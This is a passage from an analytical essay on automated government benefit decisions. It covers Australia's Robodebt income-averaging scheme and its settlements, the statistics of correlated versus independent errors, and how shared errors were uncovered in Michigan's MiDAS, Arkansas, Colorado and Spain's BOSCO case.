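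The government stopped only when it faced a ruling from the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its second-ranking law officer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. On 19 November the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action. Eight days later, in the test case *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the government consented to a declaration that the applicant's debt was invalid. It accepted that the information the decision-maker had could not establish that she owed the amount claimed.

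### What the program did and what officials did

The program mainly increased the scale of the error. Compliance officers who applied the same average without questioning it would have produced the same false debts, but at 20,000 files a year they would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Some officers would probably also have noticed a recent job loss or telephoned an employer, and so might have reached a different answer, but the software removed that chance.

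Officials were responsible for how the law was read and for how long that reading stayed in use. They chose to treat a yearly average as proof of fortnightly income, and to rely on it when a person didn't reply. The Royal Commission thought it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The scheme ran for another 34 months, about two-thirds of its life. The earlier third included a pilot and the first months of the online system, so most of the harm may well have come after the beginning of 2017.

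It took longer to establish what officials knew. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and cited the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff up" over a conspiracy. Whiteford (2021) was harsher, finding evidence that the government had ignored signs of unlawfulness as early as 2017. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

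In 2026 Justice Beach, of the same court, called the scheme's continuation from 2017 "clearly disreputable". The claimants had by then added a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly acts unlawfully and harms someone. Beach thought the case for misfeasance was even stronger from 2017 than in 2015, because the scheme's problems had become apparent. But he was approving a settlement, and no court has tried the misfeasance claim.

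The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Morrison. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a crime.

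The quality of the software had almost no bearing on the wrong debts, because a flawless program would have divided the same income by the same number of fortnights. The Royal Commission's proposals on automation therefore focus on opening the rules to outsiders. It wanted agencies to explain in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

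### Counting the people

Published totals for Robodebt range from 433,000 to 648,000 people, mainly because they count different groups. The court's 2021 figures can be reconciled by subtraction.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Debt based wholly or partly on averaging, nothing collected | 52,000 |
| Debt based wholly or partly on averaging, some or all collected | 381,000 |
| Debt first based on averaging, then recalculated, eligible for compensation | 13,000 |
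| Debt recalculated, or based on the person's own records from the start, not eligible | 202,000 |
| Everyone in the class action | 648,000 |

The first two rows add up to the 433,000 people against whom the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion. Adding the third gives 446,000, close to the 450,000 in SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. Most people in the last row had debts that officials calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar records.

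The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) counts 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people, worth A$1.751 billion. There are more debts than people because one person could have several. The figure of 526,000 people is harder to explain, since the money involved is almost the same as in the court's figures. The court's number is safer to use for averaging debts, because it comes from evidence in a case where the government admitted the averaging was unlawful.

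Some of the people with the 433,000 invalid debts may still have owed money. A debt was invalid if averaging was the only evidence for it, even if the amount happened to be right, as it was for the steady worker who reported too little. In the class action, the government argued that four of the six lead applicants had been overpaid. It still agreed to give up every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so nobody had to establish how many of the amounts were correct.

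### Refunds and two settlements

The government announced the refunds on 29 May 2020 and began paying them that July. It had collected about A$751 million, and by the time it settled the class action that November, it had returned A$707.9 million. It also reduced averaged debts to zero where people had paid nothing.

Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021. It added A$112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time the government had held their money. After the A$8.4 million in costs that the court approved at that stage, about A$260 remained for each of the 394,000 eligible people.

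In 2024, two class members applied to reopen that settlement, relying on documents the Royal Commission had made public. This led to a new agreement, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer it and A$13.5 million in legal costs.

This time people had to register. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, while the Federal Court of Australia counted about 116,000 by the March deadline. The court also admitted people who registered as late as 15 May, which probably explains the difference.

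Claimants can generally take A$1,750 without proving any further loss if the government collected money from them on an averaged debt. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment and receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

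The company that financed the reopened case asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation, and the court allowed it A$35 million. That leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each registered claimant, although any money left over will return to the government.

SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so it includes about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected. The rest, about A$1.4 billion, is refunds and settlements.

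According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

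## Is one shared error worse than many scattered ones?

Robodebt's averaging rule produced far more invalid debts than any single compliance officer could have. But an agency without the software would have employed many officers, and their mistakes would have added up too. A fair test of whether it matters how errors are grouped would compare the rule with many officers who have the same error rate.

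### The same average, a different spread

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and each has a 2% chance of a wrong decision. The agency should expect 2,000 wrong decisions a year whether the errors have separate causes or all share one, because expected values add up regardless of correlation.

Correlation affects how far the actual number is likely to fall from 2,000. Score each claim 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the number of errors is the sum of the scores. If p is the chance of an error, the variance of one score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 here. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. With N claims there are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. The covariances average r × p(1 − p), where r is the average correlation between two claims. Adding everything together gives:

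Variance of the number of errors = N p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) r)

The table applies this to three ways of deciding the 100,000 claims. In the middle row, each of 200 teams decides 500 similar claims and gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

| Pattern of errors | Average correlation | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors | Chance of 4,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
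| Independent | 0 | 2,000 | 44 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 200 blocks of 500 claims | 0.005 | 2,000 | 990 | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| One choice decides every claim | 1 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 98% | 2% |

Two claims in the same block have a correlation of 1, and two in different blocks have a correlation of 0. Only about one pair in 200 shares a block, so the average correlation is 0.005. Even this small correlation multiplies the variance by 500, because a large agency has so many pairs of claims.

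When one choice decides every claim, the 2% is the chance that the designer picks the wrong reading. The program then makes either no errors or 100,000 each year, never the average of 2,000. A government with 50 unrelated programs of this kind would expect one of them to be wrong. The other 49 would improve its overall record but would not help claimants in the one that failed.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove that when two people each face a fixed risk of death, more correlation between the risks makes the total number of deaths more variable but leaves the expected number the same. In their example, one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the other a 1 in 4 chance. If the risks are independent, both die with probability 1/8 and neither dies with probability 3/8. If the risks are as closely linked as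 possible, those probabilities rise to 2/8 and 4/8, so both the worst and the best outcomes become more likely.

Caseworkers who share guidance fall between the extremes. With an average correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation in the example would be about 6,300, nearly half of what it is when one choice decides everything.

Errors in real software also vary widely in how many people they affect at once. In 2023 many US states found a fault in the systems that automatically renew health cover under Medicaid and a related scheme for children. *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023), by CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, says nearly 500,000 people would regain cover. Thirty states reported problems, and Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that more than 100,000 people were affected, according to Becker's *HHS Medicaid coverage to be reinstated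 for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled*.

The largest blocks contribute most to the spread, because each block adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its size. If half of the 100,000 claims formed a single block and the rest stayed in blocks of 500, the standard deviation would rise from 990 to about 7,000.

### When harm grows faster than the number of victims

If each wrong decision costs someone £300 and has no further effects, 100,000 wrong decisions are 50 times as bad as 2,000, so a 2% chance of 100,000 is as bad as the certainty of 2,000. If the harm grows faster than the number of victims, the 2% chance of 100,000 is worse.

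A shared error can be worse than scattered ones when victims depend on services with limited capacity. Suppose advisers and tribunals can handle 3,000 cases a year, and everyone who receives a wrong decision asks for help. Independent errors will practically never exceed that limit. If errors come in blocks of 500, an average of about 95 people a year will be over the limit. If one choice decides every claim, the average rises to 1,940, because there is a 2% chance that 97,000 people will be over the limit and a 98% chance that nobody will.

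Unless the agency corrects the cases in bulk, the harm from waiting grows with the square of the number of appeals. If 30,000 appeals arrive together and a tribunal hears 3,000 a year, the average wait is five years and the total is 150,000 years. With 60,000 appeals, the average wait doubles to ten years and the total quadruples to 600,000 years. The backlog also delays people who are appealing for unrelated reasons.

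American disability appeals after the Great Recession show the effects of an overloaded appeal system, although the overload came from a surge in claims rather than a shared error. *Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the median wait for a hearing rose from 396 days for appeals filed in 2011 to 687 days for those filed in 2016. About 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision, and 109,725 died while waiting between 2008 and 2019.

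GAO did not try to determine whether the delays contributed to any of these bankruptcies or deaths, and people who claim disability benefits are often seriously ill. But 49% of applicants whose appeals had concluded received benefits, so many people in the queue probably had a right to the money.

### The same person, month after month

Errors can also cluster in one person's payments over time. Suppose a claimant receives 12 monthly payments, each with a 2% chance of being £300 short. Her expected loss over the year is £72, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, she has about a 22% chance of at least one short payment, but only about a 0.15% chance of three or more. If all 12 payments depend on one reading of her circumstances, she has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing £3,600.

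A claimant might cover a single loss of £300 by borrowing from a relative or paying a bill late. She is much less likely to manage that 12 times in a row, and by then she may owe several months' rent. Sharon Pantellerisco had repeated losses like this under the British benefit cap, totalling roughly £5,400 a year.

An error can affect the same person many times. A forgotten State Pension prompt, for example, could reduce a single pensioner's payments for decades. A software error may affect thousands of people but only once each. To measure the harm its errors do, an agency therefore needs to count the short payments per person as well as the number of people underpaid.

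### Errors that fall on one group

In the examples so far, every claimant has the same 2% chance of an error, but an error in a coded rule usually affects only the claimants who meet the condition that triggers it.

The faulty Medicaid systems checked whether a whole household could keep its cover, when they should have checked each member. Suppose a mother's pay rise took her over the income limit for adults. Her son might still qualify, because the limit for children is higher. But the system could not renew her automatically, so it did not renew him either. If she failed to return a form, both lost their cover, even when the state already had information showing that he was eligible. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *State Response Due Today on Ex Parte Noncompliance Issue Impacting Kids Coverage* (2023) explains that the fault mostly affected children because they can qualify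 when their parents do not.

The variance formula can completely miss harm that falls repeatedly on the same people. If a program wrongs the same 2,000 claimants every year and no one else, the annual total is always 2,000 and its standard deviation is zero. By that measure no pattern is safer, even though the same 2,000 people bear all the harm.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that reducing the spread in the total number of deaths can conflict with sharing risks fairly. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, illustrates the conflict with 1,000 people and one expected death. If two of them each have a 50% chance of dying and the rest are safe, at most two people die. If all 1,000 have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, everyone faces the same risk, but there is a remote chance that they all die. Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are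 independent. Bernard and colleagues show that transferring risk from one person to another can increase or reduce the spread in the total, depending on how the transfer changes the correlation between their risks.

An agency has to check separately how many people one fault could reach and whether the same people would suffer each time. Dividing claims into smaller blocks helps limit how many people a fault reaches, but the same people can still suffer each time if the same mistake about their group is made in every block.

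### When a shared error is no worse, or better

Many administrative errors are so small that their total harm is just the sum of the individual harms. If software charges everyone £2 too much for a fishing licence, few people will miss a meal or need a lawyer. A hundred thousand such errors made by software are about as bad as the same number made by clerks over several years.

Identical treatment can reduce the harm when people are competing. Suppose candidates are applying for a fixed number of university places. If marking software takes five marks off everyone, the same candidates get in. If human examiners take five marks off half the scripts at random, some candidates lose their places to weaker ones. But the shared error may still do harm if candidates also need a minimum mark. And if every university applies the same faulty standard, a candidate who fails it has nowhere else to apply.

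The economist Thomas Schelling gave a starker example in 1968. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of dying is the same whether they travel together or separately. Taking the same plane nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016) cite Schelling's example in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of how people weigh large losses against scattered ones. Most of the surveys they review involve imagined deaths, and they found more evidence against a preference for scattered losses than for it. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

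Fairness explains some of these choices. In another study, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or reduce the risk to 5% for the northerners and leave it at 15% for the southerners. The expected number of deaths was ten either way. All but one person chose equal doses, although this made the number of deaths slightly more variable.

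Other explanations carry less moral weight. Rheinberger and Treich discuss evidence that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the toll rises. That may explain some of the answers, but it gives an agency little reason to count each additional death for less.

More recent experiments point the other way. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, asked students to act as impartial spectators. The students disliked both risk in health losses to a group and unequal chances. Respondents in *Decomposing social risk preferences for health and wealth* (2023) were averse to collective risk but neutral towards individual risk. None of these studies asked about wrong benefit decisions, so they can't settle how much weight an agency should give to a large failure.

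People may also object to a shared fate for reasons unrelated to how many are harmed. Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes a dislike of many deaths from a dislike of having one coin toss decide everybody's fate. Giving extra weight to large death tolls seems to value a life more when others are lost with it, which many people find unacceptable. The objection to the single coin toss is about how much control people have over the risk, so it does not have that implication. A claimant might reasonably prefer a caseworker she can telephone to a program whose interpretation of the rules somebody fixed years ago, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

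### Does software make fewer mistakes?

All of this assumes equal error rates, which supporters of automation can fairly dispute. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that an automated system need not be perfect, only better than the people who do the work now. Officials get tired, forget things and favour information that confirms what they already believe. A single algorithm can treat similar cases alike across a country. The agency may also find it easier to correct an error in one program than to retrain many staff.

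Coglianese and Lai cite research in which machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data, could have reduced jailing before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a different task from deciding what "received in the month" means, so this is weak evidence about encoded rules. They also tell administrators to ask whether the remaining errors will have broader consequences, and give the example of a system that decides who gets a commercial pilot's licence. Their argument therefore allows that a less accurate process could be better if its errors have smaller consequences.

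Evidence from actual benefit decisions is mixed. Young, Compton and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, studied unemployment insurance in all 50 US states from 2002 to 2018. Each state runs its own scheme and must audit a random sample of paid and refused claims every week. In 7.34% of audited claims, auditors found a payment error for which the state agency was at least partly responsible.

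The study counted how many of five complicating rules each state had, such as a larger benefit for people with dependants. Each additional rule was associated with about 3.7 more errors in a yearly sample that averaged 874 claims, and each additional 100 claims filed electronically was associated with about 1.9 more errors.

In states with complex rules, the error rate was about 2.5 times as high where electronic filing was common as where it was not, while in states with simple rules the rates were much the same either way.

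The study measured how people filed their claims, not who or what decided them, so it does not show that automated decisions are worse. Young and colleagues suggest that the filing systems may not have followed complex law correctly. But states that invested in technology may also have cut back on experienced staff, or failed to update their systems when the rules changed. Earlier studies they cite found fewer errors with automation, including fewer mistaken overpayments in states that adopted standard federal data systems. It is plausible that automation lowers the error rate for simple rules, but this still needs proof for complicated ones.

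The audit figures also give a rough idea of how correlated errors are in practice. The error rate had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across states and years. If errors were independent and every state had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.9 points in samples of that size. By the variance formula, the wider spread implies an average correlation of about 0.04 between claims in the same state and year. Some of that correlation must reflect lasting differences between states, including how strictly they audit. Still, for 100,000 claims in one state, a correlation of that size would raise the standard deviation of the number of errors from 82 to about 5,000.

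### How much lower would the error rate have to be?

Engineers who plan for floods and industrial accidents have rules for weighing a disaster's likelihood against its size. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online textbook, describes two Dutch rules. For hazardous installations, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. The other rule, proposed for national risks, limits the expected number of deaths in a year plus three times the standard deviation.

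If caseworkers' errors are independent, about 2,000 wrong decisions on the 100,000 claims are practically certain every year. A program that gets every claim wrong has 50 times as many victims, so under the first rule that failure must be 2,500 times less likely, which is a 0.04% chance per year. The rule therefore assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of victims.

Under the second rule, the caseworkers score 2,000 plus three times 44, or about 2,130. A program with a 2% chance of a wrong reading scores 2,000 plus three times 14,000, or 44,000. To match the caseworkers, the program would need a chance of about 0.005%, or 1/400 of theirs.

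The table shows how high the chance of a wrong reading can get before the program is worse than caseworkers who err in 2% of cases.

| Caseworkers' errors | Harm simply adds up | Harm grows with the square | Expected number plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 200 blocks of 500 claims | 2% | 0.05% | 0.027% |
| Average correlation of 0.2 | 2% | 0.43% | 0.46% |

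In the last row, which is the most realistic for officials who share guidance, the program needs an error rate between a fifth and a quarter of theirs, which is demanding but conceivable. The stricter figures come from rules about deaths, whereas a benefits agency can at least repay money, so a lower value of k would be easier to defend. Even with k = 1, though, the program would need an error rate of 0.04% to match independent caseworkers.

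These figures don't distinguish slips from misreadings of the law, although software is much better at preventing slips. Suppose caseworkers make slips in 2% of cases, and there is also a 0.5% chance that the guidance they all follow is wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions is then 2,490 for the caseworkers and 500 for a program that copies the guidance and makes no slips. The program does better under all three measures in the table.

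If simplifying the law for the software raises the chance of a wrong reading to 1%, the program's expected number of wrong decisions rises to 1,000. That is still less than half the caseworkers' number, but the program now does worse under both measures that penalise large failures. If harm grows with the square, the program matches the caseworkers when the chance of a wrong reading is about 0.54%. Under that measure, preventing about 2,000 slips a year would justify adding only 0.04 percentage points to the risk of misreading the law for everyone.

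## Why do shared errors go unnoticed, and what brings them to light?

An agency can stop a wrong reading only after someone notices it. When people decide the cases, the first clue is often that two of them disagree. Suppose two independent reviewers decide the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Only the first is wrong in 9% of cases and only the second in another 9%, so they disagree in 18%. Both are wrong in only 1%.

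If the agency runs the same program twice on the same file, the two results never disagree, however often the program is wrong. Reviewers who share training or guidance fall somewhere in between. If p is each reviewer's chance of error and r is the correlation between their errors:

Chance that both are wrong = p² + r p(1 − p)

Chance that they disagree = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

| Two reviewers, each wrong 10% of the time | They disagree | Both are wrong | Share of one reviewer's mistakes that the other contradicts |
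|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 1% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 72% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 45% |
| The same code, run twice | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The error rate is the same in every row. A manager who tracked only disagreement would see it fall from 18% to zero and might well conclude that quality had improved.

Claimants make the same comparison informally. Two neighbours on the same wage have reason to ask why if one receives £400 and the other £100. If a program pays both of them £100, neither has reason to suspect a mistake. A second reviewer, whether a separately written program or an AI model auditing the files, helps only if it can reach a different answer.

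### Testing a program against its own rule

Agencies usually test their software by comparing its results with the specification. For the invented benefit, a tester might create a claimant with wages of £600 on 1 July and £600 on 31 July. Under the specification, the program should add all wages dated in July and deduct half the total, so the tester expects £100. The program returns £100 and passes. More tests of this kind could catch every typing mistake in the code and still miss this error, because the expected answers are based on the same flawed specification.

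Engineers call this kind of check verification. Validation means checking whether the specification itself meets the need, which here means complying with the law. To validate the rule, someone has to work out the right payment from the statute without looking at the specification. Mears's *You reap what you code* introduces research of this sort by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, which compared how Universal Credit handles claims, decisions and disputes with the legislation behind it.

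Sampling real decisions has the same weakness. If 1% of claims include a double wage, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But a reviewer who follows the agency's manual will also deduct half of £1,200 and mark the £100 payment as correct, however large the sample is.

### Why appeals are a weak signal

An appeal can expose a misreading that internal checks miss, because the judge does not have to follow the agency's manual. Most people never appeal, though. Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, when a computer system called MiDAS was deciding many of them. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and no one had appealed 62,784 others.

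The agency reversed about 44,000 of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the people who did not appeal were not mostly guilty. Even if all 4,955 appeals had been justified, about nine in ten wrongful findings would have gone unchallenged.

Agencies can also concede a case before a judge rules, which helps the claimant but leaves no decision for others to rely on. The Guardian's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* reports that the agency withdrew roughly 8,500 fraud cases from the appeal system to review them itself. Deb Fragel, who helped claimants with their appeals, described people taking time off work for a hearing and learning when they arrived that the case had been dismissed.

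The cases that do reach a judge are spread across many judges. Suppose a program wrongs 10,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and the agency concedes half of those appeals. That leaves 250 hearings. If 50 judges share them over a year, each judge sees five, scattered among several hundred unrelated cases, and has no particular reason to connect them.

A lost appeal does not point clearly to a bad rule either. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General found judges upheld only 8% of Michigan's fraud findings. But judges sided with the agency in only 21% of its other cases, so losing was normal for it. The agency pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it did not have before. This is often true, and it makes it hard to tell whether the agency lost because a rule was faulty or because a payslip arrived late. Even repeated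 losses may not be enough. The Australian government kept Robodebt going after about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging.

### What is easier to check in code

Once someone suspects a shared error, software is easier to investigate than a department of caseworkers. An investigator can give the program an invented claimant, change one fact and run it again. For example, changing the date of the second wage from 31 July to 1 August raises the July payment from £100 to £400. The same test is less reliable on a caseworker, because she may remember the first file or be more careful with the second.

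If the system logs the data and rules behind each decision, the agency can then search for everyone else with two wages in a month. A lawyer can also compare the encoded rule with the statute, if the agency lets her see it and a programmer helps her understand it.

These advantages depend on how the agency built the system. *The Automated Administrative State* reports that early American benefit systems lacked audit trails, records that would have let someone trace the reason for a decision. In the four cases below, outsiders found the errors in different ways, and how long that took depended largely on what they could see.

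### Michigan: a legal clinic sees the pattern

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and replaced thirty-year-old software. The state wanted to save money after the 2008 recession. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that state auditors had found the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, as it adopted the system.

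Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) explains that the system, like Robodebt, averaged earnings, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. A woman who lost her job halfway through the quarter could therefore truthfully report no earnings for the weeks after and still appear to be lying.

MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her online account and gave her ten days to answer. The system searched up to six years back, and many people had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts. If she missed the deadline, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system recorded fraud. The agency could demand up to four times the original benefit, plus interest.

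The agency's own figures showed that, within a year, suspected fraud rose fivefold and the penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million. These increases were a warning sign, but an agency that buys software to catch more fraud expects them and could easily mistake them for success.

Steve Gray, who directed a free legal clinic at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2015) that he had noticed a big rise in fraud cases around the time the new system arrived. "We're seeing case after case after case" of honest people charged with fraud, he said. The clinic could compare cases because it saw many claimants, while a judge saw one at a time. FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015) reports that Gray and a colleague, Luke Schaefer, asked federal officials to intervene.

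The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after federal pressure, press coverage and a class action. It took longer to agree to review past cases. The governor's office argued that state law barred reviews of cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, replied that the US Department of Labor did not think this limit applied where the state had failed to follow federal rules, according to Michigan Public (2016). WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reports that the federal government could have withheld $100 million if the state refused to re-examine the cases.

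The best-known figure about MiDAS comes from the first large review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. When the agency finished reviewing every finding that people had not appealed, the share with no fraud was lower but still very high.

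| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency said that in most of the reversed findings, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore repeated two mistakes, treating a quarterly average as proof of weekly earnings and a discrepancy as proof of dishonesty.

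The second row of the table tests the two-reviewer model. Investigators probably caught some mistakes, though part of the gap between 85% and 44% may exist because the computer referred different sorts of cases to them. But many of the cases staff handled still relied on averaged wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement. The agency had by then reversed 6,872 of them, and it attributed 72% of those reversals to averaged wages. So in about a third of the cases staff handled, a person had looked at the file and the agency had still used the same faulty average, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

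Litigation continued long after the agency had changed its methods. A federal settlement in February 2017 committed it to human review of fraud allegations, and state law now also requires human involvement. The agency began refunding $20.8 million. Claimants had filed a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015, and the state contested it for seven years before the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek compensation. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022.

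A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan puts the class at about 3,200 of the 40,000 or more people accused, an average of roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Michigan Public (2022) explains that the settlement excluded anyone whose money the state first took before a cut-off date. Two of the companies that worked on MiDAS settled another suit for a combined $180,000.

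Michigan launched a replacement system, MiUI, in November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants to automate routine procedures to give staff more time for unusual claims. This works only if the software can identify unusual claims, and MiDAS could not do that for someone who had worked half a quarter.

### Arkansas and Colorado: questions in court and rules on paper

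In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive. Before that, nurses had visited people to assess their needs. *The Automated Administrative State* reports that the change harmed nearly half of recipients, and that some severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet.

One man, an amputee, lost care hours because the system recorded that he had "no foot problems". A nurse visiting him at home would have seen the mistake at once, but a tester comparing the software with its specification might have missed it, because "no foot problems" can be literally true of someone who has no foot.

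Claimants found it almost impossible to get an explanation from the agency. They challenged the system in federal and state courts, where lawyers could question the officials and the algorithm's designers under oath. Under that questioning, the officials admitted how little they understood the system. But a lawsuit in one state does not fix the same software elsewhere, and New York was still using the algorithm in 2020.

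In Colorado the mistakes were in the rules themselves. The legal scholar Danielle Citron described them in *Technological Due Process* (2008), and she and Ryan Calo summarise her findings in *The Automated Administrative State*. The Colorado Benefits Management System ended Medicaid cover for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. It refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which Colorado law did not allow. It also made staff ask applicants whether they were "beggars".

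Anyone who compared those rules with the law could have seen that they did not match. But the system was using more than 900 rules that the state had never put through notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites objections. Programmers had in effect made new law, mostly by mistake or inattention, without the publicity that normally lets outsiders catch errors.

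### Spain: seven years to see the code

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills. After the government tightened the rules, existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018, and electricity companies used government software called BOSCO to check whether they qualified. By the deadline, about 1.5 million households had the discount, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports half a million refusals. Stricter rules could explain some of the fall, so the totals did not prove that BOSCO was making mistakes.

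Individual complaints revealed more. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies, heard from several people whom BOSCO had turned down. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) describes a widowed pensioner who applied on the basis of low income. Her pensioner status entitled her to the discount even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her without considering that status.

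Civio could recognise the mistake because it had worked through the eligibility rules itself. In 2018 it had built an app to help people with the discount, and the app reached more than 300,000 of them (Civio, *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed*, 2019). Civio reported errors to the government and asked for BOSCO's source code.

In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over BOSCO's technical specification and the results of tests showing that the program matched its functional specification, but refused access to the code. The documents were useful, and Civio revealed that year that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people. But the documents weren't enough to determine whether the program contained other errors, and a program can pass tests against its specification even if the specification misreads the rule.

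Two courts then sided with the ministry. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court ruling that ended the case, reproduces the appeal court's reasoning. The appeal court held that copyright protected the code and that publication could help hackers get into connected databases that hold tax records and details of people's disabilities. It also thought that applicants lost nothing, because BOSCO was only a tool and judges could still review the legality of each decision. That is true for applicants who appeal, but it means that shared errors have to be discovered through appeals, the weakest of the available signals.

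Spain's Supreme Court reversed the decision on 11 September 2025 and granted access. It accepted that copyright and security matter, but required authorities to weigh them against the public interest rather than treat them as automatic grounds for secrecy. The code contained no applicants' personal data. The court also reasoned that openness can improve security, because it encourages authorities to take precautions and lets independent experts find weaknesses. The ruling does not bind other countries. French law has treated source code as a government document since 2016, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. A Dutch court refused a request for the code of a parliamentary app.

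### Who has a duty to look?

The Spanish ruling gives outsiders a right to look for errors but does not require the ministry to look for them. American law mainly gives each claimant a right to a hearing. Gilman argues that individual hearings cannot deal with failures on this scale, and proposes that agencies test fraud-detection systems before using them and publish data on the results. US states' weekly audits of unemployment claims are not designed to test fraud accusations against people who claimed years earlier.

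Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, lists the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act among the laws that govern digital social protection. The data protection regulation limits fully automated decisions with serious effects, whether the software uses machine learning or a few hand-written lines of code. It also requires a risk assessment before some kinds of processing begin. But its safeguards against a particular decision mostly help the person who objects to it.

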